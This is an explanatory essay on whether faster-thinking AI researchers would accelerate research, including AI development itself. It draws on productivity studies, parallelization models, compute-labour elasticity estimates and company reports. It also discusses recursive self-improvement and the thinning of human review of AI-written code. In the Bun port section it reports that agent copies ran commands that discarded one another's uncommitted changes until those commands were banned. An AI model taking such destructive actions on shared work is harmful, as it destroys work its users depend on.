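Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as their example. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is a speed-up of only 1.15 times, though the planners may have already allowed for some improvement. If "most" means at least half, the work went at least five and a half times faster in the last two years than in the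 eleven before, and at that pace the whole genome would have taken four years or less. A team of fast minds might have reached the better methods much earlier, but it would still have had to build the machines and find out whether they worked.

The reply applies well to waits that come from a choice of method. In the emulation schedule, a team with plenty of time to think could grow many kinds of neuron at once, to cover every question it might later ask, and so need fewer batches. It could also simulate some of the neurons' chemistry, although with present algorithms each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. The team would still have to grow at least one more batch to check that the rules were right, so the first step would take at least a few months.

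Faster thinking shortens research less when the research is about what happens over time. Researchers who want to know whether a mouse remembers a maze after a month have to wait a month. An emulated mouse could get through the month sooner, but they couldn't compare it with a real mouse until the month had passed. Doctors sometimes use a stand-in, such as a change in the blood that predicts later illness. This can save years, but they can trust the stand-in only after someone has checked it against the illness itself.

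Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers already replace tests with thought when they have to. Programmers test constantly because tests are quick and easy to run, while the designers of a space probe think for years because they can launch it only once. But the probe's designers can rely on physical laws and parts whose behavior earlier tests have measured very precisely. Biologists have no model of the human body that is nearly as good, so they must run more experiments before they can replace them with thought. How much time a fast mind could save depends a great deal on how good the existing models of its subject are, and this varies more between fields than Yudkowsky and Soares allow for.

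### What happened when programming sped up

Software is a fair test of these ideas because AI already writes much of the code and few of the delays are physical. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, matching the pairs on how active they had been over the previous twelve weeks. They used the earlier year because many people who now appear not to use AI do use it privately.

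AI coding tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Their combined effect shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing a product.

| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
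| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, since these cannot release software. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than releases. If the extra lines of code mean that code was really written faster, Amdahl's law implies that writing code was only about a quarter of the work behind a release. The share could be higher if many of the extra lines were padding.

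Demirer and his co-authors attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that more of one adds little without more of the other. On Jones's scale, 0.25 corresponds to a θ of −3, a stronger bottleneck than in his typical research field, though the comparison is loose because the two models divide up the work differently. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not. The study mostly leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

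At one mid-sized software firm, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to double pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

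Not all of that came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with that of other developers at the firm in the same months, and their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance. Conditions at the firm were also unusually favourable, since it didn't limit how much AI its developers could use. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects that began in 2022 or later, and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

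Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The firm avoided a backlog by having software do more of the checking, which is the kind of redesign that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of the changes they approved.

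It is harder to tell whether the checking remained as good. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes than before, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. Pull requests that showed traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review, although the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI.

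## Is one fast researcher worth more than many ordinary ones?

A laboratory can get fifty times as much thinking by running its researchers at 50 times normal speed or by employing fifty times as many. Both supply the same number of researcher-years, but in most research the fast team would get much further by the same date.

Suppose a theory depends on 40 problems, and each takes a researcher a month to solve. If the problems are independent, 40 people can finish in a month. Now suppose ten of the problems form a chain, and nobody can start one until the previous one is solved. That chain is the critical path, and the theory takes at least ten months, however many people work on it. A single researcher running at 50 times normal speed solves all 40 problems in 24 days.

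Some calculations have the same structure. To predict where a set of billiard balls will be after a thousand collisions, a program works through the collisions in order, because each one affects the next. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, in an online companion to their paper on serial computation, point out that complexity theorists have known for half a century that some problems resist parallel work. On such a problem, extra serial computation achieves something that no amount of parallel computation can. (This is a widely held conjecture, which nobody has proved.)

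Researchers seldom know in advance which problems form the chain. Fifty people who start on the same day may spend months on approaches that one early result would have ruled out, and several may make the same discovery. Trammell (2026) contrasts this with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory owner who doubles every input can make twice as many goods, but two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. People can avoid repeating one another's work by talking, but that also takes time, and a group of fifty contains 1,225 pairs who might need to talk.

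### The parallelization penalty

Economists who study growth combine all these losses in a single exponent, usually written λ:

research output per year ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.4, doubling the staff raises output by only 32 per cent, and fifty times as many researchers produce 4.8 times as much. This shortfall is the parallelization penalty. A team that runs at 50x avoids the penalty because it is no larger than before. It does 50 years of work in a calendar year, so it produces 50 times as much on the thinking part of a project.

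| λ | Output from 50 times the staff | Increase in staff needed to match a 50x speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50x | 50x |
| 0.7 | 15x | 270x |
| 0.4 | 4.8x | 18,000x |
| 0.2 | 2.2x | 310 million x |

At λ = 0.4, a laboratory of ten people would need about 180,000 to keep up with a 50x version of itself.

Nobody knows λ with any precision. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter, but that parameter is hard to measure on its own. If a field doubles its staff and progress barely speeds up, the new people may be getting in the way, or the remaining problems may be harder. Long-run growth figures mix the two effects. The value of 0.4 is therefore only an illustration, and λ probably varies a good deal between fields.

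The choice between speed and numbers also depends on what each costs. If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, one mind at 50x costs the same as fifty at 1x and produces about ten times as much. Speed costs more than that for language models on today's chips. By the rough calculation for eight H100s, one copy running alone is only 3.5 times as fast as each of 256 copies sharing the chips. The table below applies λ = 0.4 to that hardware, which costs the same however many copies it runs. Speed and output are relative to one copy at the slowest speed.

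| Copies sharing the chips | Speed of each copy | Total research output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| 256 | 1 | 9.2 |

The best of these arrangements is 64 copies, each running at a little over twice the slowest speed. At λ = 0.7, the 256 slow copies would produce the most. A company with a limited budget would therefore buy some speed but would not use all its hardware to run one fast mind.

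### Is there a limit to useful numbers?

Even with a steep penalty, the standard formula implies that enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes. If one team of engineers needs a year to double the productivity of a robot factory, then at λ = 0.4, about 630 billion such teams could do it in ten minutes.

Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the example of a robot factory to argue that this is implausible. Engineers have to find, install and test an improvement, and they probably need several rounds before the factory makes robots any faster. With today's tools, only a limited number of engineers can do useful work on the project at once.

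Trammell calls the means of raising that limit "parallelization technology". It includes anything that helps people divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would qualify, because engineers could test many changes at once. Another example is the software that Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model:

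effective research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that people can use in parallel)

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers and can organise up to 30,000. Adding more will speed up its research until it reaches that limit. If it grows to 100,000, the last 70,000 will contribute nothing unless it finds a better way to organise them. Trammell thinks this limit has rarely mattered because there have usually been too few researchers to reach it. Automation could change that, because a company might multiply its AI researchers much faster than it learns to organise them.

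The ceiling matters most if AI systems do all the research on AI and each improvement lets a company run more of them on the same chips. Standard models predict that progress will keep accelerating if the software has improved faster than research effort on it has grown. Trammell finds that the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
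|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology as a whole | It still accelerates, but less sharply |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Its rate may rise, but doesn't go on rising |

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI, and he says that hardly anyone has studied the question. (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper he co-wrote, make a rough estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.)

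He proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. They might try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or hold one another up. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that size changes. Keeping the time fixed helps distinguish the harm done by crowding from the growing difficulty of a long project.

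Trammell also suggests examining the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works well without the others, people could in principle have found them all at the same time. If some help only once others are in place, people probably had to find them in order. This would be cheaper than a new experiment, but it could miss part of the chain, because one improvement may have given somebody the idea for another even if the two work separately. NanoGPT is also an easy case for a large group, since each attempt is short and gets an automatic score. The ceiling could be much lower for a problem where it takes months to tell whether an idea is good.

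Serial speed is more valuable when there is a limit to how many researchers a company can use. A company that already has all the AI researchers it can organise gains nothing by adding more, but it can still gain by running the existing ones faster.

Faster thinking would not remove what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Training a model takes a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. More chips let a company train more models at once, but beyond some point they don't shorten the training of any one model. A two-week training run would last almost two subjective years for a researcher running at 50x speed. Faster chips would shorten the run and might also speed up the researcher. Speeding up researchers by giving each of them more chips would not shorten the run, and would leave fewer chips for it. The time a full round of improvement takes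 also matters for runaway feedback. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't head for infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He adds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for any such date.

A company also could not avoid working in sequence by trying every possible combination of parameter values at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, the model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a storage device large enough to hold them all.

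### Fast bosses and slow colleagues

Hanson expects organisations of emulations to use speed where coordination matters most, usually at the top. He has described a firm with 256 workers in teams of four, each team with its own manager. An ordinary firm would need another 21 managers above those 64 line managers, in three layers of 16, 4 and 1. A single boss running at 21x could do the thinking of all 21, and would know about every team first-hand. In an eight-hour day, the boss would have 168 subjective hours, or more than two and a half for each line manager. The line managers would move to faster hardware for their meetings, so an hour's conversation would take less than three minutes of real time.

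For the same reason, Hanson thinks it would be tempting to have one very fast mind write all the parts of a large software project. He acknowledges that one mind is unlikely to suit every task as well as a group of specialists would, and that it loses time whenever it switches between tasks.

If the workers were sped up too, 16 of them at 16x could do the work of 256 at 1x, with four line managers instead of 64, and the boss would have far less to coordinate. Hanson gives two reasons why firms might still run only the boss fast. Most jobs need to be done by a particular time, and finishing much sooner brings little extra reward. Fast minds also need to live close together, and space in the best locations is expensive.

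Neither answer is a strong reason to slow down a research team. A cure is worth having early, and Hanson himself expects people to use faster minds for long projects and for races against competitors. Distance matters little at moderate speeds. If two minds at 1,000x must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk comfortably, two minds at 50x could be 300 kilometres apart.

Colleagues who can't speed up are a bigger problem. Suppose a researcher needs an hour with an ordinary colleague after every 40 hours of her own work. At 1x, the two take 41 hours. At 50x, her own work takes 48 minutes but the meeting still takes an hour, so the total is 1.8 hours and she is only about 23 times faster. Hanson expects emulations that talk often to settle on a few common speeds, which would avoid most of this loss. A team therefore gets the full advantage of 50x only if its members all run at about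 that speed and rarely need anyone outside the team.

### A hundred copies of one researcher

AI systems may pay a smaller parallelization penalty than people do. Trammell notes that new copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. They presumably won't leave to start a rival company. He thinks that replacing human researchers with AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, although a limit would remain.

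On the other hand, copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for how large this effect could be. Suppose n advisers make equally accurate guesses, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Averaging their guesses is then as good as averaging the guesses of this many independent advisers:

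effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent advisers, and so are a million. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine. Research involves much more than averaging guesses, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much a laboratory would lose by using copies.

The objection applies just as much to a single fast researcher. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that insight is fundamentally serial, so adding more AI agents doesn't help to produce it, while a system that thinks 100 times faster could fit a year of insights into a few days. The claim about adding agents is too strong for insights that depend partly on luck. Suppose anyone who works on a problem has a 10 per cent chance of solving it in each year of thought. If fifty people work on it independently for a calendar year, there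 is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one will solve it. One researcher running 50 times faster has the same chance, but only if each subjective year is a fresh attempt. If she keeps returning to the same mistaken assumption, the extra years improve her chance much less.

A fast team therefore needs different kinds of minds as much as a slow one does. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. He considers the copies' similarity a severe limitation at present.

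### A program that was easy to divide

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, which makes the port about 33 times faster. He used about 50 automated workflows for the different stages and ran up to 64 copies at once. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 lines each. Because each copy was also fast, the 33-fold gain doesn't show how much came from using many copies.

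The work divided well because Bun's programmers had already made most of the difficult decisions over the previous five years. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what makes such a job suitable for many agents. Bun consisted of 1,448 Zig files, and agents could translate different files at the same time. The old code specified what the new code had to do. After the translation, the compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) produced a list of about 16,000 errors that the agents could divide among themselves. Bun's tests made about a million checks and were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. An agent could usually check whether it had fixed a fault without asking anyone.

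Dividing the work still took some organisation. About two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to interfere with one another because they all shared one set of files and some ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies into four groups of 16, each with its own set of files.

The main stages also had to happen in order. Sumner and Claude wrote rules for the translation and tried them on three files before the agents translated the rest. The agents then had to make the program compile, run and pass the tests. Sumner's log shows that they added more than 750,000 lines in the first nine hours, but none of the new code worked yet. Most of the remaining ten days went on the later stages, which were harder to divide among agents, partly because rebuilding the program takes minutes. Anthropic's method for such projects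 lets only one process rebuild the program, so that dozens of agents don't each start their own build.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells access to Claude, so neither account is independent. However, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Anthropic's coding tool, and concludes that the new version of Bun is running on millions of devices. The file names confirm that Anthropic uses the new version, but not that it is free of faults. Anthropic counts 19 faults found after Sumner merged the new code, all since fixed, and puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 at its standard prices.

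Mike Krieger, another Anthropic employee, had more left to work out when he moved a different program from Python to TypeScript. He was redesigning the program as well as translating it, so he couldn't just tell the agents to copy its structure. He had them complete the whole port, used the result to revise his instructions, threw the code away and started again. He kept only the third version. Extra agents could have shortened each attempt, but he couldn't have run all three at once, because he needed the mistakes from one to write the instructions for the next.

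## How much would faster researchers speed up AI research?

Experiments in AI research are training runs and tests of trained models. Computers carry out nearly all of them, and researchers don't have to follow patients or grow cells. If faster thinking can shorten research timelines anywhere outside mathematics, it should do so here. But the experiments need chips, and people who work on AI disagree widely about how much that would limit the speedup.

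### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) estimates the effect of giving researchers fifty times as long to think by considering the effect of giving them a fiftieth of the time, which is easier to picture. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is the main author, and he wrote it with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The three companies in their thought experiment all try to improve AI algorithms, the methods that get a more capable system out of the same chips.

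| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |
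| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company where AI systems running at 50x have taken over the research, so its 50 years pass in one calendar year. Its ten million chips don't speed up with its researchers, so they supply only ten million chip-years in that time, equivalent to 200,000 chips over 50 subjective years. All three companies therefore have the same total computing power and differ only in labour.

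Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If so, having 50 times as long, five times the staff and some better researchers makes at least a tenfold difference. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as long as NormalCorp, 50 times the staff and a much better typical researcher. Greenblatt argues that this step should also be worth at least 10x, and his best guess is about 20x. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would do little better, has to explain why faster thinking stops helping at about human speed.

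Part of the 50x comes from AI systems working around the clock, which Greenblatt counts as a factor of three, so they would need to think at most 17 times faster than a human researcher. He also assumes that each AI researcher at 50x uses about ten H100s. All 200,000 would then use two million chips, a fifth of the company's total. His estimate leaves out the savings from running the same systems more slowly, which are large on today's hardware.

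The 20x combines speed, staff numbers and quality. Greenblatt gives no figure for speed alone, but his assumptions allow a rough split. He treats 50 times the staff as worth about 3.2 times the output. Multiplying that by the 50x speed-up gives AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting quality. If progress rises with a fixed power of effective labour, and 160 times the labour gives 20x, then the speed-up alone gives about 10x. If better staff count as another factor of three, it gives about 7x. Both figures apply only to algorithms. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, and the thought experiment holds the number of chips fixed.

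### Would the two steps match?

Greenblatt concedes several reasons why the step up to AutomatedCorp might matter less than the step down to SlowCorp. Crowding gets worse as a company grows, so he cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but increased AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. With a λ of 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger one, each change has about a threefold effect. He also assumes that the AI researchers are varied enough that they don't all miss the same ideas, which is a generous assumption about 200,000 copies.

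People also need days to get started on a project, so a year of work may achieve much more than 52 times what a week does. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one to compensate. He adds that 50 years might bring a similar advantage over one year, but he expects that effect to be weaker.

The best researchers matter more than typical ones. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains many more researchers of a kind NormalCorp already has, so SlowCorp may be slowed down more than AutomatedCorp is sped up. To make the comparison symmetrical, AutomatedCorp would need some researchers far better than any human. Greenblatt left them out to keep the example simple, and because he expects the first fully automated laboratories to look more like a large group of excellent researchers.

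A company that spends its money well will also have balanced its staff against its chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where cutting a farm's water to a hundredth of the usual amount destroys most of the crop, but multiplying it by a hundred adds little. He doubts that this matters much in AI, because the computing power used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012. Research kept advancing through that change, so it can't have depended on a narrow balance between chips and people. This is good evidence that extra chips remain useful, but weaker evidence that extra thinking would remain useful with the same chips, which is what AutomatedCorp needs.

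At some point, more thought must also stop helping because researchers have already worked out the best experiments to run. Nobody knows how close today's laboratories are to that point. Greenblatt asks his readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans, whose AI researchers are only as good as the median human one, and who have about as many chips. In the aliens' version of the three-company comparison, NormalCorp would resemble the human SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp would resemble the human NormalCorp. Some aliens would presumably say that chips were already the bottleneck and that faster thinking would hardly help, but they would be wrong if the human SlowCorp really would progress far more slowly than NormalCorp. Greenblatt concludes that people who can't tell whether they are in the aliens' position should expect the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to help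 about as much as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

One easily measured difference is that the aliens have far more computing power per year of thought than human researchers do, while AutomatedCorp has far less. If testing an idea takes some minimum amount of computing, the gains from speed could continue up to human speed and run out soon after. Greenblatt accepts that experiments, or a reliable account of how AI research works, could break the symmetry, but he doesn't know how anyone would produce a reliable account without the experiments.

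Several readers thought the original SlowCorp was unfairly handicapped. One pointed out that its staff wouldn't know what to do with 625,000 chips each, and that a normal large training run takes longer than a week. A company that had always been short of thinking time would have developed different methods. It would split its training runs across so many chips that they finished in a day, and it would use automatic searches for much of the tuning that people now do. This SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less. The reader argued that only this smaller loss is evidence about AutomatedCorp, because the rest comes from changing a company's circumstances overnight. He could not guess how large the smaller loss would be.

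Another reader gave every company 50 years and 200,000 chips, and changed only how much the staff worked. SlowCorp's 800 people come in for one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's staff work for one month a year, and the chips keep running while they are away. SlowCorp then no longer has to fit a long training run into a week, a problem Greenblatt had asked his readers to ignore. The reader expected the new SlowCorp to achieve much more than the old one, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. Both revisions reduce the expected loss from slowing researchers down, so by Greenblatt's reasoning they also reduce the expected gain from speeding them up.

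### Can thinking replace computing power?

The main objection to a large speed-up is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. But researchers with more time to think can choose their experiments better and learn more from each. How far extra thinking can make up for limited computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

Suppose the two inputs count equally and the elasticity is 0.5, which corresponds to a θ of −1 in Jones's model. Research output is then:

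output = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ thinking + 1 ÷ computing power)

If both inputs start at 1, 50 times the thinking raises output to 2 ÷ (0.02 + 1), or 1.96, which is already close to the limit of 2 that Jones's example reaches with unlimited growth. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity | Output with 50 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.25 | 1.3x | 1.3x |
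| 0.5 | 1.96x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 4.5x | 16x |
| 1 | 7.1x | no limit |
| 2 | 16x | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is below 1, the two are complements and a shortage of chips eventually stops progress from speeding up, whereas above 1 they are substitutes and enough labour can make up for any shortage. AutomatedCorp has nearly 500 times NormalCorp's effective labour if quality counts as a factor of three. With equal shares for labour and chips, that speeds up research about 22x at an elasticity of 1, 7x at 0.8 and just under 2x at 0.5. Greenblatt's guess of 20x therefore implies an elasticity of about 1.

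In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to staff, and a company's response shows how easily it can replace one with the other. If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company will use four times as much computing per employee if the elasticity is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5.

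Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from company accounts where those existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements, and the price of computing from chip rental rates. They estimated the computing power used in research from one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

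Whitfill and Wu made two estimates. The first treats computing power as the input that matters, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. If a company's computing power and the computing needed to train its largest model both grow tenfold, it can run no more experiments of that size than before. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

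| Data used | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| All except 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is the only value in its column below 1. This matters less for a single large speed-up than it seems to, because with equal shares the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300x. It matters more for whether progress could keep accelerating by itself.

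The second estimate looks weaker than the first. It allows for the growth of training runs by including training computing as a control. But Whitfill and Wu had assumed that research computing is always a third of training computing, so the control nearly reproduces the quantity they are trying to explain and leaves little variation for prices to explain. The same assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant across all four companies and the whole decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. But they also note that adding the control changed the answer a great deal, which should not have happened if computing power alone were the right measure.

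With equal shares, 50 times the thinking speeds up research about 19 times if the elasticity is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt suggested that a company short of chips could aim for a smaller final model. He reckoned that it would take a little over four years of algorithmic progress to make up for using 1,000 times less computing in training. Researchers who really did work 20 times faster at the smaller size would make that progress in about eleven weeks. A critic agreed that this might work, but doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

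### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers put a similar question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They asked them to imagine that each employee of their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing as before, and the copies would run on extra chips not taken from research.

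| Researcher | One of their past projects | Progress over 3 to 5 years | Progress over 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 1.5x | 2x to 3x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x | no estimate |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | no estimate | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | no estimate | 3x | 5x to 10x |

Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. If the 900-fold increase in thinking counts in full, that range corresponds to elasticities between about 0.5 and 0.9. Two of the researchers expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods, while the fourth expected it to fall from 10 times to about 3 times.

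Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. They disagreed about how much of that time better thinking could save. Estimates of the benefit ranged from 5 per cent to a factor of five for never having a bug in an experiment, and from 5 per cent to a factor of ten for running experiments at a smaller size wherever possible. One researcher thought that assigning people and chips to better projects could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while another said it hardly mattered.

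Some researchers expected small experiments to gain more than large ones. Writing the code is most of the cost of a small experiment, so faster programmers could run many more. Large experiments would gain less because researchers usually test the code at a small size first, which leaves fewer bugs to fix. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

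These are the guesses of five people the interviewers found through their own professional contacts. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. All five answered before AI agents were doing much research, so none had seen a laboratory where AI did a large part of the work.

### What the companies report

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The participants included researchers from leading AI companies, as well as officials and forecasters. They discussed several ways the automation of AI research might go. AI might take over more and more of the work, with each improvement speeding up the next. It might take over the work but produce improvements too small to keep progress accelerating. A few tasks that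 AI can't do might limit the overall speed of progress, as Amdahl's law describes. Or people might keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do.

The participants found it hard to agree on what evidence would show which of these possibilities was right. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software tools and thought someone would soon fix them. Likewise, when AI takes over another task, an optimist can say that research will now go faster, and a sceptic can respond that the task was unusually easy to specify and check and that the remaining ones are harder.

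Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far in September 2026. The company says that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction in more than 90 per cent of the work. Claude does not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

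Anthropic used its own models for much of the measurement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is self-reported, and those evaluators have not yet checked it.

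The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If everything Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times faster. If Claude also halved the time for the other tasks it helps with, research would go about 2.4 times faster. If people spent the time they saved on checking Claude's output, there might be no gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, much as it did at the software firm that He and colleagues studied.

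Two other accounts from inside the laboratories are less systematic, since each is one person's impression of tasks that suited the tools. One well-known researcher told the CSET workshop that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used his company's tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

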